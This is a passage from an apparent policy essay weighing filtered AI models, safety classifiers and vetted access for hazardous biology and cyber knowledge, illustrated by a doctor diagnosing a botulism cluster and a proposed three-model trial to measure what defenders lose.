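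Anthropic's results table gives no cybersecurity scores for Fable 5.2. On the CyScenarioBench test, for example, it compares Mythos 5.2 (76.3%) with Opus 5.5 without safeguards (67.6%). These are different models, and neither has the restrictions placed on public users, so the differences in score reflect how much better Mythos is than Opus, not what an ordinary user loses. The table also lists 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber on CyScenarioBench, but the two companies' scores come from different tasks.

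A hospital's IT department would need to know how well Fable 5.2 performs with its safeguards on, including the answers that come from Opus 4.8. The gap between its performance with and without safeguards would probably be modest for finding flaws in source code, which Anthropic allows Fable's users to do, and much larger for writing exploits.

To measure missing knowledge, researchers have to compare models trained on different text, as Rathi and Radford did. The loss was severe in their small models, but their results don't establish how severe it would be in a commercial chatbot.

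### A doctor with four paralysed patients

Suppose a doctor in a small hospital sees four adults in two days with double vision, drooping eyelids and weakness spreading from the face down to the arms, but no fever. The pattern suggests botulism, a rare paralysis caused by a bacterial toxin, often from badly preserved food. The toxin is a recognised bioweapons threat, so a broad filter could remove ordinary medical pages about it along with the dangerous ones. The doctor has never seen a case and doesn't have vetted access to an unfiltered model.

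She describes the patients to a public chatbot. If the developer's filter was narrow and kept clinical descriptions, the model could suggest botulism straight away. If the filter was as broad as O'Brien and colleagues' strictest one, the model might suggest a stroke or Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that also causes spreading weakness. Either is a reasonable guess for one patient but a poor one for four at once. A filtered model with good general medicine might still recognise that a cluster points to a shared cause and tell her to call the public health department, which would be the right advice even though the model couldn't name the disease.

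The filtered model becomes much more useful once she has the department's guidance on botulism. It can compare the patients' signs with the list and point out that doctors should give antitoxin early, without waiting for laboratory results. It can also draft questions about shared meals and use the answers to work out which dish to suspect. O'Brien and colleagues' tests with supplied abstracts are evidence only for the simpler of these tasks.

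Finding the right document is the hard part when no one yet suspects botulism. A hospital could connect the chatbot to a library of guidance on rare infections and poisonings and have it search by symptoms. The developer wouldn't need to vet anyone for this, because the guidance is public.

A specialist model would help with cases the guidance doesn't cover. For example, the standard test may be negative, or the weakness may keep spreading after the antitoxin. Someone then has to judge whether the toxin is an unusual type by interpreting the bacterium's genome and combining studies that no guideline has summarised. A model that had learned the research on these toxins should be much better at that. But the doctor doesn't have the genome or the equipment to sequence it, so she would send samples to a reference laboratory, and the scientists there are the people who need accounts.

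She would be better off with Anthropic's current models than with a strictly filtered one. Since the August update, Fable might well answer her question itself. If the classifier treated the question as toxicology, Opus 5 would answer instead, and it has probably learned the signs of botulism.

### Whose work needs the knowledge

How much these losses matter depends on who does the work that needs hazardous knowledge. Specialists' work benefits everyone else. An engineer who finds a flaw in Firefox protects every user who installs the update, and a company that learns to recognise a disguised toxin gene in DNA orders protects the public. Specialists also wrote the guidance the doctor used. Using the best models seems to make a difference to this work. Help Net Security reports Anthropic's claim that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found for an unnamed security firm had been missed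 by every other frontier model the firm tested. If a few thousand people produce most of the defences, and developers can identify and admit them, the public loses little by having a filtered model.

On the other hand, attacks hit ordinary workplaces such as hospitals and water utilities. A specialist can find and describe a flaw, but somebody at each of these places has to work out whether it affects them. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks says that a capability only 200 organisations have "barely moves the needle for the industry". He adds that annual vulnerability disclosures have grown from around 6,500 to over 48,000 in a decade. Boehm was welcoming the release of Fable 5, but at that point it still sent high-risk cyber requests to a weaker model, so the public got less capability than his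 argument would support.

In medicine, an ordinary user may be the first to detect an attack. In October 2001, an infectious-disease doctor at a Florida hospital suspected anthrax in a patient before the authorities knew about the contaminated letters. A state laboratory then helped to confirm the diagnosis. Its expertise was essential, but it would have had nothing to test if the doctor had missed the signs.

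Whether vetted access restores most of what filtering removes depends on how much harm each failure does, as well as on the number of failures. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 specialists each do 200 relevant tasks a year, and having only a filtered model would make them fail an extra 30 in every 100. Vetted access would then prevent 600,000 failures a year. Suppose also that five million doctors each see one relevant case in ten years, and the filtered model would make them miss an extra 10 in every 100. That adds 50,000 missed cases a year, which vetted access wouldn't directly prevent. Specialists account for 92% of these extra failures, but if a missed case does more than 12 times as much harm as a failed specialist task, most of the harm comes from the missed cases. Missing the first case of an outbreak could easily be that much worse.

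In software, the value of AI help is probably spread widely among defenders, but most of them mainly need help with programming, configuration and patching, which a sensible filter would leave alone. Biological research is more concentrated, so vetted access suits it better. Recognising disease is the exception, but developers can keep clinical descriptions of dangerous diseases in the public model's training data, because a page on how to recognise botulism, for example, is of little use to someone trying to produce the toxin.

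### A trial with three versions of a model

An experiment could replace the invented 30 and 10 with measurements. The researchers would need three versions of one model:

- A filtered model without biology or cyber classifiers.
- An unfiltered model with the classifiers the public gets.
- A less-restricted version, which is the same unfiltered model with those classifiers off.

If the developer gave the filtered model and the less-restricted version the same refusal training, the two would differ only in knowledge. Comparing the less-restricted version with the unfiltered model behind classifiers would show how much defenders lose when the classifiers block answers.

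The researchers would give the same defensive tasks to people with vetted access and to people without it, such as hospital doctors and volunteer software maintainers. They might ask participants to identify the cause of a cluster of illness or decide which of 20 reported flaws to repair first. They would randomly assign each participant the filtered or unfiltered model without saying which, and give half of each group a library of documents. Because some people without vetted access would be using the unfiltered model, the sessions should take place on supervised machines, with tasks whose answers are safe to reveal.

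To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 70% to 60%, the researchers would need about 350 attempts for each combination of model and user group, or 2,100 in total. They would need more if each person did several tasks, or if they wanted to measure the library's effect separately. Detecting a fall from 70% to 40% would take only about 40 attempts per combination.

Anthropic has run a related exercise with its own models, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes results from the company's safety report on Mythos 5.2. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and in one about rare earths, 14 of 16 said the same. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. These are participants'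 and graders' judgements, not results from a trial in which people attempted the work with a filtered model.

The exercise also shows why a trial has to grade the quality of the work: a participant could finish quickly, feel the model was indispensable, and still hand in a poor plan. No report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model sometimes overestimated how new an idea was or cited literature that was only superficially relevant.

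Getting suitable models would be the main expense. O'Brien and colleagues' public models aren't chatbots, and even the unfiltered one may be too weak to help a virologist. Filtering could then seem harmless only because the unfiltered model gave little help. An AI company would have to train a strong filtered model or, more cheaply, build a strong model with removable modules and switch those modules off for some participants.

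If doctors did as well with the filtered model and a library as with the less-restricted version, they would have little need for vetted access. If they did much worse, admitting more specialists wouldn't help them, and the developer would have to filter less or improve the library. Doctors might also do badly with all three versions because they didn't know what to ask, in which case filtering would have done them little harm. If admitted specialists did equally well with the less-restricted version and the filtered model with a library, there would be little reason to keep an unfiltered model.
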